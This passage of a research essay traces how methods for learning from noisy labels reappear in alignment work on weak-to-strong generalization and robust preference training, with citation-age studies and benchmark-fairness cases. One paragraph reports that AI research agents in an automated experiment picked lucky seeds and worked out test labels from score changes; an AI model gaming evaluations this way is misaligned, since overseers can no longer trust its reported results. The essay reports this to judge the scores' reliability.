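Here H(q) is the entropy of the prediction, which is highest when all classes are equally probable. The second part is entropy minimization, which Grandvalet and Bengio proposed in 2004 for learning from unlabeled data. In 2013, Lee proposed pseudo-labeling, which takes a model's most probable class for an unlabeled example and trains on it as if it were correct. The confidence loss makes such a label for every example and averages it with the teacher's label.

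Burns and colleagues cite all three works when describing the loss. They also cite a survey of noisy-label research, DivideMix and generalized cross-entropy, and they call their teachers' errors "much harder to address than uniform label noise" because the errors depend on the example. Their brief tests of other noisy-label methods are consistent with that description. Neither generalized cross-entropy nor stronger weight decay or dropout improved on ordinary training. Training only on the 5% to 20% of labels the teacher was most confident about helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not once they reached 70% to 80%. Burns and colleagues did not fully tune these methods, but the failure of generalized cross-entropy is unsurprising because its theory mainly concerns errors without a learnable pattern.

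### Expansion theory

A teacher that always gives the same answer to the same question makes no random errors. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue that even instance-dependent noise describes such a teacher's labels poorly, because each example's error rate is either 0 or 1. A student that can tell all the examples apart could copy every mistake, but it can still improve on the teacher if copying a mistake also forces it to make new ones on similar examples.

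*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) had already made this idea precise for self-training, in which a model learns from an earlier model's predictions. Two examples are neighbors if small changes, such as cropping an image, can make them nearly identical. The data expands by a factor of c if every small enough group of examples from one class has a neighborhood at least c times its own size.

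Suppose the student has to match the teacher's labels and also give neighbors the same answer. If it copies the teacher's mistakes on some group of examples, it also gets their neighbors wrong. With enough expansion, more of those neighbors have correct labels than there are mistakes in the group, so copying the mistakes lowers the student's overall agreement with the teacher. Wei and colleagues proved that

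student's error ≤ [2 / (c − 1)] × teacher's error + [2c / (c − 1)] × μ

where μ is the share of examples so close to another class that even a perfect classifier would treat some neighbors differently. The proof requires c to be above 3 and the teacher to be wrong on less than a third of each class.

In this formula, c can be at most 1 divided by the teacher's highest error rate in any class. For a teacher with 75% accuracy in every class, c is at most 4. If c is 4 and μ is zero, the student's error is at most two thirds of 25%, or about 17%. For a teacher with 90% accuracy in every class, the bound can be as low as 2.2%. The guarantee no longer holds if the teacher's mistakes are neighbors only of each other, for example if the teacher mislabels questions with double negatives and the student represents those questions as a separate group.

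Lang and colleagues extended the theory to students that treat most neighbors alike rather than all of them, and to teachers that leave some examples unlabeled. For a fully consistent student, their bound is

student's error ≤ disagreement with teacher + a(1 − 1.5c)

where a is the teacher's error rate. Here c measures how many of the wrongly labeled examples have neighbors in any large group of correctly labeled ones. A perfect student disagrees with the teacher on exactly a share a of the examples, so the bound on its error is below the teacher's error only if c is above two thirds.

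The test used film reviews and a very crude teacher, which called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible" and negative if it appeared less often. The student was a linear classifier on features from a pretrained language model. The table gives the worst of five runs, with the bound calculated from a slightly tighter formula.

| | Teacher's error | Measured c | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
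|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected the teacher on negative reviews but not on positive ones, as the bounds suggested. It also did much better than guessing on reviews the teacher left unlabeled, with error rates of 16% and 29%. The test was small, and the search for the least favorable value of c was only approximate, but few theories in this area have had any such check on real data.

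### When students outperform their teachers

Later theory mostly explains why a student fails to copy its teacher completely. One reason is a limit on what the student learns. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves that a student whose training is restricted, for example by stopping early, can filter out noise in the teacher's predictions. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes the same effect as a cutoff, where the student learns the teacher's useful components while the other components barely move from their starting values.

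More labels from a weak teacher are not always better. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its setting, training on weak labels does not lead to the right answer even with unlimited data, because the teacher's bias remains. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes one case in which the student outperforms the teacher only if the number of teacher-labeled examples is within a certain range, and another in which a wide enough student keeps benefiting from more labels.

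A student can also outperform its teacher because of its own knowledge. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that a student can learn a task's easy features from the teacher and get the hard ones from its broader pretraining. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), the student learns the hard features from the training examples. The teacher labels an example correctly because of an easy feature, and the student then learns a harder feature that appears in the same example. With plenty of data, the student in this setting quickly becomes almost perfect, but it can forget what it learned if training continues on the wrong labels.

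A teacher's accuracy only partly predicts how useful it is. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks and attributes the student's gains to knowledge that one model had and the other lacked. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves that which of several teachers is best depends on which of their errors the student would inherit, so two equally accurate teachers can differ greatly in value.

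### Methods from noisy-label research

Burns and colleagues' failure with confidence filtering left open whether filtering works. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether a label is correct, then kept the labels it scored highest. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The teachers were OLMo2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, and each student trained on the same number of labels.

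| Accuracy (%) | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Student before training | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| Trained on the teacher's most confident labels | 75.1 | 85.7 |
| Trained on the most trusted labels | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| Trained on correct labels | 81.2 | 87.0 |

The trusted labels worked about as well as correct ones, and about 98% of those from the Qwen teacher were correct. But the filter needs correct labels from a similar task, and it works less well when the task's format changes.

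The same table shows a weakness of PGR. Before any training, OLMo2-13B scored 31 points above its teacher, which would count as a PGR of 81%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement from the untrained student. On that scale, randomly chosen labels recovered 12% of the possible gain, and trusted labels recovered 96%.

Other methods change the loss or the labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) consistently improved students with reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the prediction and the target in the usual formula. It is also one of the two terms in symmetric cross-entropy, a 2019 loss for noisy image labels. For two classes, its slope with respect to the student's probability is −log[f_w / (1 − f_w)], where f_w is the teacher's probability. This slope is zero when the teacher is undecided, so the example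 has no effect on the student, whereas ordinary cross-entropy would pull the student towards 50%. *DC-W2S* (2026) uses ideas from data pruning, which means training on a well-chosen part of a dataset, to select the most useful examples from noisy data on biological reasoning.

AI agents have also arrived at several of these ideas. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment at Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 search for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student on preference labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

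One of the agents' methods estimates a separate error rate for each label and alternates between correcting the labels and retraining the student, much like the expectation-maximization methods for unreliable annotators. It reached a PGR of 78%. Another method, which reached 75%, keeps examples whose neighbors in the student's internal representation have the same label. A third, which reached 68%, is a curriculum that starts with the teacher's most confident labels and adds the rest later.

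The scores probably overstate how good the methods are. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some picked lucky random seeds or worked out test labels from changes in the score. Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on new datasets, and both worked on math but only one worked on code. They also tried the error-rate method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect the model's initial preferences, as they measured them, were too weak to correct the labels.

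### Where the analogy with noisy labels fails

Classic experiments on noisy labels start from a network with random weights, which has to learn the whole task from the labels. A pretrained student may already be able to do the task and need the labels only to specify which task to do. *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* treats the problem as transfer learning, in which the labels draw out knowledge the student already has. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, some students trained on labels from much weaker teachers even did worse than the same models without fine-tuning.

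This prior knowledge may make the language results too optimistic. GPT-4's pretraining data probably included many questions and answers like those in the tests, whereas a superhuman model's data couldn't include examples of superhuman work. Burns and colleagues therefore also tested image models pretrained without class labels. Two such students, trained on labels from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had PGRs of 42% and 58%, so weak labels can also draw out knowledge that was never explicit in the pretraining data.

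A second difference is that language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and may become very good at predicting human mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had no particular practice at imitating smaller models. To simulate an extreme case, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's label to every question, so that the student could easily copy it. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

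A model may also learn its human supervisors' misconceptions from human writing. The label and the model's prediction are then wrong in the same way, and the confidence loss reinforces the mistake. Filters that remove labels differing from the model's predictions would also keep the wrong label.

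## How the older ideas reached alignment research

Author lists and reference lists show that alignment research did not reinvent most of the methods with good evidence. Burns and colleagues credit older research for their confidence loss, though other alignment papers present an old formula as new or omit the most closely related work.

### Researchers who worked on both problems

Robust DPO is the clearest example of alignment research drawing on older work, because Nagarajan Natarajan worked on both the Robust DPO paper and the 2013 paper on noisy labels. The Robust DPO paper, by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, cites the 2013 paper for its noise model and again under related work.

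However, they don't cite it where they derive the loss. There they observe that random flips change the log-odds of a preference, and they look for a loss that restores them. In the introduction, they call the result a "novel loss function". Someone who read only those passages could think the method was new. Nishimori and colleagues describe robust DPO as an adaptation of techniques for noisy labels.

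Nishimori and colleagues' own method, SymPO, has a similar history, through Masashi Sugiyama's earlier work on symmetric losses. They describe symmetric losses as well known for tolerating label noise, and they base their proof of robustness on an earlier proof.

Sugiyama also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Cai and colleagues on corrections for unreliable verifiers. Three of its six authors, Tongliang Liu, Gang Niu and Sugiyama, had also co-written *To Smooth or Not?*, the six-author 2022 paper on negative label smoothing by Wei and colleagues. The overlap is almost certainly not a coincidence. Cai and colleagues also keep the older vocabulary, with a "backward" correction that makes the reward "unbiased". Wei and colleagues had already credited backward correction to Natarajan's 2013 paper.

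Natarajan carried over a method from that paper. Sugiyama, Liu and Niu had long experience with noisy labels, but others had invented some of the tools they used, including backward correction. A shared author is also weaker evidence when that author is a senior researcher with hundreds of papers, such as Sugiyama, who may have contributed little to any one of them.

### Unbiased DPO and asymmetric losses

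Unbiased DPO looks more like a rediscovery, because Wang and colleagues present their framework as independent work and cite neither of the older papers on loss correction.

But two of unbiased DPO's five authors, Xianming Liu and Xiong Zhou, already knew the field. Both had co-written *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a study of image classifiers. The two papers give the same email address for Liu at the Harbin Institute of Technology, so the match rests on more than names. The 2021 paper cites Natarajan's 2013 paper for its noise model. The unbiased DPO paper doesn't cite the 2021 paper either.

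The papers also share the idea of an asymmetric loss. Zhou and colleagues multiply the loss for each possible label by a weight, such as the probability that an annotator would choose that label. They call the loss asymmetric for those weights if minimizing the weighted sum always makes the model fully confident in the label with the highest weight. Symmetric losses have this property whenever a single label has the highest weight. Other losses may need that label's weight to exceed the others by a large enough factor.

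With two labels, the weights are 1 − ε for the correct label and ε for the wrong one. In unbiased DPO, it is safe to overestimate the flip rate. Wang and colleagues call this "parameter downward compatibility", and it is the same as the asymmetric property for two labels. If a developer assumes a flip rate of 20%, for example, the loss has this property as long as correct labels outnumber wrong ones by at least four to one.

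Wang and colleagues may still have derived the formula independently, but part of the theory probably came from the earlier work. They cite some older research, but none on correcting noisy labels. Three of their 39 references appeared before 2017: Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper and two papers on classification theory from 2004 and 2006.

### An audit of fourteen methods

The table classifies fourteen methods by how they probably came to resemble older ones. The sample is hand-picked, so the counts can't show how common each route is. "Open" means the mechanisms are similar but the link to the older work is unverified.

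| Method | Nearest older idea | Evidence of a link | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | Unbiased loss, 2013 | Shared author, and a citation for the noise model | Inheritance |
| SymPO | Symmetric losses | Shared author, and a citation for the proof | Inheritance |
| Verifier-noise corrections | Backward and forward correction | Three authors from noisy-label research, same terms | Inheritance |
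| Generalized preference optimization | Losses for two-class classification | Citations for individual losses | Cited import |
| ROPO | Small-loss selection and robust losses | Citation for the filter | Cited import |
| FocalPO | Focal loss | Credit in the method's name | Cited import |
| Weak-to-strong confidence loss | Bootstrapped labels | Citation where the loss appears | Cited import |
| Dr. DPO | Distributionally robust optimization, negative tilting | Credit for the first, no citation for the second | Part import, part likely rediscovery |
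| Unbiased DPO | Forward correction, asymmetric losses | Two shared authors, no citation for either | Part inheritance, part possible rediscovery |
| Conservative DPO | Label smoothing | Connection drawn in a later paper | Open |
| PLC-DPO | Relabeling, as in DivideMix | Similar mechanism | Open |
| RE-PO | Dawid and Skene's annotator model | Similar mechanism | Open |
| DAPO's dynamic sampling | Skipping examples that produce no update | Similar mechanism | Open |
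| *Hard Examples Are All You Need* | Hard-example mining | Similar mechanism | Open |

There is enough evidence to judge nine methods, and none is clearly entirely a rediscovery. The best candidate is the negative tilting in Dr. DPO, which is only part of that method. Even there, a missing citation doesn't prove the researchers were unaware of the older work, as unbiased DPO shows.

The way methods were selected for the table probably makes rediscovery look rarer than it is. A method can be included only if someone has noticed an older version of it, which is much easier when the newer paper cites the older work. Ideas that researchers rediscovered without knowing their history are therefore the most likely to be missing.

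The papers on robust DPO and unbiased DPO acknowledge the general field but not the source of the formula. A reader who follows their references will usually find the right area of research but may miss the matching result.

Generalized preference optimization credits the older work more fully. Tang and colleagues listed six losses from what they call "decades-old literature". Three of them had no counterpart in preference training yet, so the older literature directly supplied new methods. It also explained a failure that the IPO paper had recently described, in which DPO keeps increasing its margins without limit. Tang and colleagues point out that logistic regression is known to do the same when a classifier can separate the two classes perfectly.

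The evidence that ROPO's loss came from noisy-label research is less direct than the evidence for its filter. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes the loss as inspired by the unhinged loss and reverse cross-entropy, both from noisy-label research. The formula fits this description, but the description comes from other researchers. Similarly, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that label smoothing could motivate conservative DPO, but this doesn't establish where Eric Mitchell got the idea. They also mention a second team that used the conservative DPO loss to train reward models.

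### How old the references in AI papers are

When Robust DPO cited a 2013 paper in 2024, the reference was much older than most in AI research. Several studies have measured the age of references. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) did so for about 71,500 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the field that includes language models, by subtracting each cited paper's year from the citing paper's year.

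About 62% of the references were to papers from the previous five years. The share of references that were at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014, then fell to 17.5% in 2021. Singh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the rise of deep learning, strengthened by the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. They stress that these numbers don't measure forgetting, because only an expert can judge whether an author left out relevant work.

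The number of old papers cited also fell less than their share of references, because papers had 42% more references in 2021 than in 2014. If a typical paper had 100 references in 2014, 30 of them old, its counterpart in 2021 would have 142, about 25 of them old. On these averages, authors cited somewhat fewer old papers and many more new ones.

*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) compared NLP with other fields, using about 300,000 papers in 15 fields posted on a preprint server between 2013 and 2022. The table shows the average age of the references in six of those fields.

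| Mean age of references (years) | 2013 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | 10.9 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Artificial intelligence | 17.6 | 8.7 | 7.2 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.2 |
| Partial differential equations | 14.9 | 16.1 | 17.2 |

The mean, averaged over the four AI fields, fell from above 12 years to below 7. Part of this decline comes from the "artificial intelligence" category, where the mean fell by more than five years between 2013 and 2014. Without that category, the average fell from about 10.5 years to 6.5. Most of the decline came before 2018, so neither DPO nor RLVR can have caused it.

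Nguyen and Eger think a field that produces new knowledge quickly will naturally cite newer papers, so they don't consider this a bias. A rough calculation supports them. The number of AI papers in their data grew from about 3,000 in 2013 to 37,626 in 2022, or about 32% a year. If growth had always been that fast and researchers cited earlier papers at random, their references would average about four years old. The actual average was nearly seven, so by this standard AI researchers favor older work. However, some of the growth came from more people using the preprint server. If the true rate was half as high, random citation would give an average of about seven years, close to the actual figure.

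Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, dispute the explanation. From a catalogue of about 240 million papers, they sampled 1% of those in each of 20 broad fields, taking at least 30,000 per field. In their data, which runs from 1980 to 2023, citation of work more than ten years old fell from its peak by 12.8% in NLP and 5.5% in machine learning. It also fell by 4.6% in linguistics and 2.8% in mathematics, whereas Nguyen and Eger found references getting older in the branch of mathematics they studied.

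To test whether growth was responsible, Wahle and colleagues divided the average citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers. NLP still showed a decline of 10.4%, and they concluded that growth does not directly drive the trend. This is a poor test, because dividing by the logarithm of a growing number of papers should make the decline larger. It also doesn't compare the papers authors cited with the papers available to them, which a test of the growth explanation needs to do.

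The studies also disagree about how much older work NLP papers cite. Singh and colleagues found that 17.5% of references in NLP papers were at least ten years old in 2021, while Nguyen and Eger put the share below 4% a year later. The trend is more reliable than the exact numbers, since all three studies found that NLP papers have cited newer work since about 2015.

None of the three studies covers the years after 2023, when most of the methods in the audit appeared. The reference list for unbiased DPO is one newer example. Its entries have a median age of three years and a mean age of 6.5, and two thirds are from the previous five years. The mean would be 4.8 without Bradley and Terry's paper, so a single classic formula can make a list of mostly recent work look considerably older.

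### Why the closest ancestor goes uncited

Someone searching for work on corrupted rewards could easily miss the papers on mislabeled images, because the vocabulary varies. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues write of a flip rate, and Zhou and colleagues call the same quantity a noise rate. Cai and colleagues write of a "stochastic reward channel", and El Mansouri and colleagues of rewards corrupted by "Bernoulli noise". These differences could plausibly explain why researchers who came from reinforcement learning would miss the connection. They don't explain the case of unbiased DPO, since two of its authors had published on noisy image labels.

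Benchmarks may help explain why papers leave out older methods. Authors have to cite the methods they compare with their own, and older methods rarely have published results on new tasks. Wang and colleagues compared unbiased DPO with conservative DPO, IPO, robust DPO and Dr. DPO, all from 2023 or later. The original forward correction had no published win rate on dialogue. Reviewers who know only the recent comparisons would have no obvious reason to ask for a comparison with forward correction.

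The older work also had different goals. Its guarantees cover classifiers, so a team that needs a new proof for language models may reasonably call its result new, even if the loss function is old.

The field's speed is another likely cause. DPO appeared in 2023, and by the end of 2024 at least four variants offered protection against flipped labels: conservative DPO, robust DPO, ROPO and Dr. DPO. Researchers competing at that pace have reason to publish quickly and little time to search a decade of work on images. The citation studies are consistent with this pressure but don't separate its effect from that of growth in the number of papers, which would also make references more recent.

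In the early 1960s, the sociologist Robert K. Merton argued more generally that independent discovery by several people is the norm in science. He reasoned that a discovery becomes likely once enough people have the same problem and the knowledge needed to solve it. Many discoveries appear to have a single author only because others stopped working when they saw the result in print.

DPO turned alignment into two-class classification, so a few lines of algebra were enough to derive forward correction for flipped labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues wrote it as the ordinary loss under a model of noisy preferences. Wang and colleagues reached the same formula by working out how noise distorts the margin and reversing the distortion. In 2025, Cai and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues each published backward corrections for noisy rewards.

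Merton's account makes independent rediscovery more believable but also harder to establish, because the knowledge that makes a result easier to find often includes the older work itself, absorbed through textbooks, courses or later papers. Wang and colleagues, for instance, could have worked out every step themselves and still have taken the question and the form of the answer from the robust DPO paper they cite.

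Merton also described "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so well known in a field that authors use it without citing its source. Tang and colleagues, for example, credit the logistic loss to a 2009 textbook, although the loss is much older. Label smoothing may have nearly reached this point, since it is a routine setting in many training programs. Forward correction probably hasn't, so common knowledge is a weaker excuse for not citing it.

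## What rediscovery costs and what it gains

Overlooking older work can harm a field as well as deny proper credit. Researchers may repeat old mistakes in testing, compare new methods with weak versions of old ones, or give a known formula a new name. All of these problems have occurred in post-training research, but missing citations only partly explain them.

### Random flips and real errors

Researchers who study noisy labels often flip labels at random in a clean dataset so that they know exactly which labels are wrong. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) checked whether results from these tests carry over to real errors. They collected images through Google searches and had three to five people check each label. They then replaced up to 80% of the images in two clean datasets with mislabeled ones from the web, and made a second version of each dataset with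 random flips at the same rates.

The table shows accuracy on Mini-ImageNet, averaged over ten noise levels. Bootstrapping mixes each label with the network's prediction, and MentorNet gives more weight to examples with a low loss. MentorMix combines MentorNet with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

| Accuracy (%) | Random flips, from scratch | Web errors, from scratch | Random flips, pretrained | Web errors, pretrained |
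|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.3 | 64.9 | 82.3 | 81.6 |
| Bootstrapping | 60.1 | 65.5 | 83.1 | 82.7 |
| MentorNet | 61.8 | 65.1 | 82.9 | 82.4 |
| MentorMix | 70.9 | 67.0 | 84.2 | 83.3 |

In networks trained from scratch, web label errors did less damage than random label flips but were harder to correct. MentorMix improved accuracy by 12.6 points with random flips but only 2.1 with web errors, and MentorNet improved it by 3.5 points with random flips and 0.2 with web errors. Accuracy also fell much less after its peak with web errors. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that networks may not learn the regular examples first. Early stopping and small-loss selection rely on networks learning those examples first.

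*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* used paid workers to relabel the CIFAR training images for its CIFAR-N datasets, with three workers per image for CIFAR-10. About 18% of the individual labels were wrong. A harder version uses a wrong label wherever at least one worker made a mistake, which raises the error rate to 40%. The comparison data has artificial errors that confuse classes at the same rates, such as trucks labeled as cars, but don't depend on the individual image. A statistical test strongly rejected the hypothesis that the human errors were also independent of the individual image.

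The table uses the harder version. I calculated the column for artificial errors by adding the published gaps to the scores on human labels.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%), 40% wrong labels | Artificial errors | Human errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7 | 77.7 |
| Forward correction | 86.9 | 79.8 |
| Co-teaching+ | 85.9 | 83.3 |
| Negative label smoothing | 87.0 | 83.0 |
| DivideMix | 92.9 | 92.6 |

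Human errors did more damage here than artificial ones, and the remedies also helped more against them. Co-teaching+, a later version of co-teaching, was slightly worse than ordinary training on artificial errors but 5.6 points better on human ones. On CIFAR-100, the two kinds of error gave similar results. Tests on artificial errors therefore overstated the value of the remedies in one study and understated it in the other, so they are a poor guide to how well a remedy handles human errors.

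### How researchers tested the preference methods

The main experiments for seven of eleven robust preference methods added only random flips as errors. The seven are robust DPO, unbiased DPO, SymPO, ROPO, Dr. DPO, PerpCorrect and collaborative reward modeling. The tests of PLC-DPO added both random flips and tied pairs, while RE-PO's main tests used existing labels without added flips. Only the tests of flipping-aware DPO and Cho and colleagues' GAPO used flips that depend on the responses.

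Most of the seven also had tests on unaltered preference data, which contains real errors. But nobody knows which of those labels are wrong, so a better score there could have other causes.

The older warning applies to at least two of these methods. Dr. DPO beat DPO at every noise level in its own random-flip test, but it did worse than DPO at flip rates of 20% and above when Cho and colleagues flipped labels according to response length. Robust DPO's advantage also disappeared when Xu and colleagues made flips depend on the pair. Newer work still uses the simple assumption. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) extends preference training to separate scores for parts of a response, but one of its noise models is almost the same as robust DPO's, with a fixed flip probability.

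Rediscovery is not to blame for this. Robust DPO and SymPO both have authors who had worked on noisy labels, and Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Tongliang Liu and Gang Niu, who co-wrote the CIFAR-N paper, later co-wrote the corrections for unreliable verifiers, and those corrections did get tested with real checkers.

A more likely reason is that preference data has no reliable labels to check annotators against. CIFAR came with such labels, so it was easy to tell when a worker had made a mistake. A preference dataset would need many annotators per pair to come close. If annotators err independently on 25% of pairs, the majority vote of three is still wrong on 16%.

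### Weak baselines in metric learning

An earlier example of unfair comparisons comes from metric learning, which trains the embeddings used in face recognition and image search. Papers reported accuracies more than twice those of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that most of this progress disappeared in a fair comparison.

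Some papers paired their new loss with a stronger network than the older methods used. Most papers had no separate validation set, so they chose settings by test accuracy. The old losses were also poorly implemented. One 2016 paper used only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch, or 16 of the 496 possible pairs for a batch of 32. It also set the margin of the triplet loss to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1. Many later papers copied the resulting low scores instead of rerunning the old losses.

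Musgrave and colleagues tested every loss with the same pretrained network, tuned each one with 50 rounds of automated search on validation data, and averaged ten final runs. On a dataset of bird photos, the 2006 contrastive loss produced a correct nearest match for 68.1% of images, the highest score of all 14 methods. On photos of cars and of products, it scored about three to four points below the best method.

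The best scores on those two datasets came from CosFace and ArcFace, two losses from face recognition. Metric learning papers had consistently left them out, although nothing about them is specific to faces. The field clearly missed better results by overlooking a neighboring one. The copied baselines are a different problem, since the papers cited the contrastive loss rather than overlooking it.

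### The same problem in preference training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, ran a similar check on eight losses for preference pairs. They first trained each model to imitate good answers, then applied each loss, usually with at least six values of β and up to four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

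| Score (%) | DPO | IPO | SimPO | ORPO | APO-Zero | NCA | Cal-DPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama-3.2-3B, win rate | 91.2 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 87.2 |
| Arena-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B, win rate | 19.0 | 19.1 | 21.5 | 20.9 | 17.3 | 15.1 | 15.2 | 13.5 |
| Six math tests, Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy | 32.8 | 32.3 | 31.5 | 32.8 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 31.0 | 30.8 |

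On summaries, tuning mattered far more than the choice of loss. All eight tuned methods were within 5.4 points of each other, while adding an adjustable β to ASFT, which originally had none, raised its win rate by 43.4 points. A paper that compared a new loss with untuned ASFT could therefore have reported a large improvement that had little to do with the loss.

On the larger models, each of the first four losses in the table still beat each of the last four. The first four are pairwise losses, which depend on the gap between the two responses' scores, while the last four push each score up or down separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that research on ranking search results had often found the same advantage for pairwise losses. Someone choosing between these designs could have learned something from that older work.

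Their comparison included none of the losses designed for wrong labels. Including robust DPO would be especially useful, because it has produced large gains in some experiments and none in others.

A larger study in 2026, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, put 51 algorithms into one codebase, so that supervised runs differ only in how they compute the loss. It reports that the ranking of algorithms can reverse as models get larger. If so, the method that does best in a fair comparison on a small model may still be the wrong choice for a large one.

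### Noise in the evaluation of reasoning models

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers evaluate math models and cites the metric learning study among earlier warnings. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Across nine models and 20 random seeds, scores on the math tests had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Running the same model on different hardware changed its AIME score by up to eight points.

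They then retested published models, using ten seeds on the smallest benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting point for many of these models, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. With that much variation, two single runs of this model would differ by more than five points nearly half the time, while two ten-run averages would differ by that much only about 2% of the time.

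The three Open-RS models, trained from it with reinforcement learning, were reported to gain 10–15%, but in the new tests they scored between 28.9% and 31.3%, which is not a significant improvement. DeepScaleR improved clearly, to 37.0%. Reinforcement learning also helped models that had no earlier instruction training. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%, although the developer's instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%.

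*DataFlex-RL* (2026) made stricter comparisons of methods for choosing training prompts. GRPO with uniformly sampled prompts raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 7.8 points. None of eight methods for selecting or reweighting the data was reliably better, and their averages were within one point of each other. According to the study, this doesn't prove the methods equivalent, and longer training or other settings could reveal gains. But the result is a reason to doubt small advantages from a single run, including some of those reported for hard prompts.

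### One formula with two names

ASFT, short for aligned supervised fine-tuning, shows how a new name can hide a familiar loss. It gives each response a score based on its odds:

r = log[π / (1 − π)]

where π is the model's probability for the response, adjusted for length. The part of the loss that uses preferences is

−log σ(r_better) − log σ(−r_worse)

The sigmoid function σ undoes the log-odds, so σ(r) = π and σ(−r) = 1 − π. Substituting these gives

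−log π(better) − log[1 − π(worse)]

Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that this is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no classification, with the better response labeled 1 and the worse one labeled 0. The second term is the "unlikelihood" loss that Welleck and colleagues introduced for text generation in 2019.

Recognizing the formula had a practical benefit. The full ASFT loss adds a −log π(better) term to make the model imitate good answers, but the preference part already contains that term. Gorbatovski and colleagues dropped the extra term and started from a model already trained to imitate good answers. ASFT's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 11.4% to 16.4%. ORPO has a similar overlap, and its win rate rose from 13.4% to 24.1%.

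New names can also confuse later readers. *PORT* describes ROPO as a form of label smoothing that adapts to the estimated noise level, but ROPO is closer to symmetric losses and small-loss selection. Older fields have the same problem. Musgrave and colleagues note that one metric learning loss has three names, N-Pairs, InfoNCE and NT-Xent.

Connecting a new method to older theory is useful even when the connection is made late. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies GRPO's update as a U-statistic, a kind of average over subsets of a sample that statisticians have studied since the 1940s. Existing theorems about U-statistics can now help explain how GRPO behaves.

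### The case for rediscovery

When researchers find a result again without knowing the original, they test the idea anew. For example, unbiased DPO's lead over robust DPO matches the older finding that forward correction usually beats backward correction in deep networks. Wang and colleagues don't cite that finding, so they had no obvious reason to tune their experiments to match it. But the test is only partly independent, because two of them already knew the field.

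Deriving the same formula twice is weaker evidence. It confirms the algebra but says little about whether the method works.

Looking for earlier versions also takes time. For a formula as simple as forward correction, deriving it again can be quicker than finding it.

Experimental findings take much more work to rediscover than formulas. Jiang and colleagues needed about 800,000 annotations and hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours to show that randomly flipped labels are a poor substitute for the label errors found in web data. A researcher short of time should therefore search for old experiments before old formulas.

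The older robust-learning experiments may not apply to language model post-training. Many rely on long training and a short list of possible outputs, and post-training often has neither. They also rely on fixed targets, but *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that RLVR doesn't repeatedly fit one reference text.

These differences can make an old remedy harmful, as small-loss selection was in Yang and colleagues' RLVR experiments.

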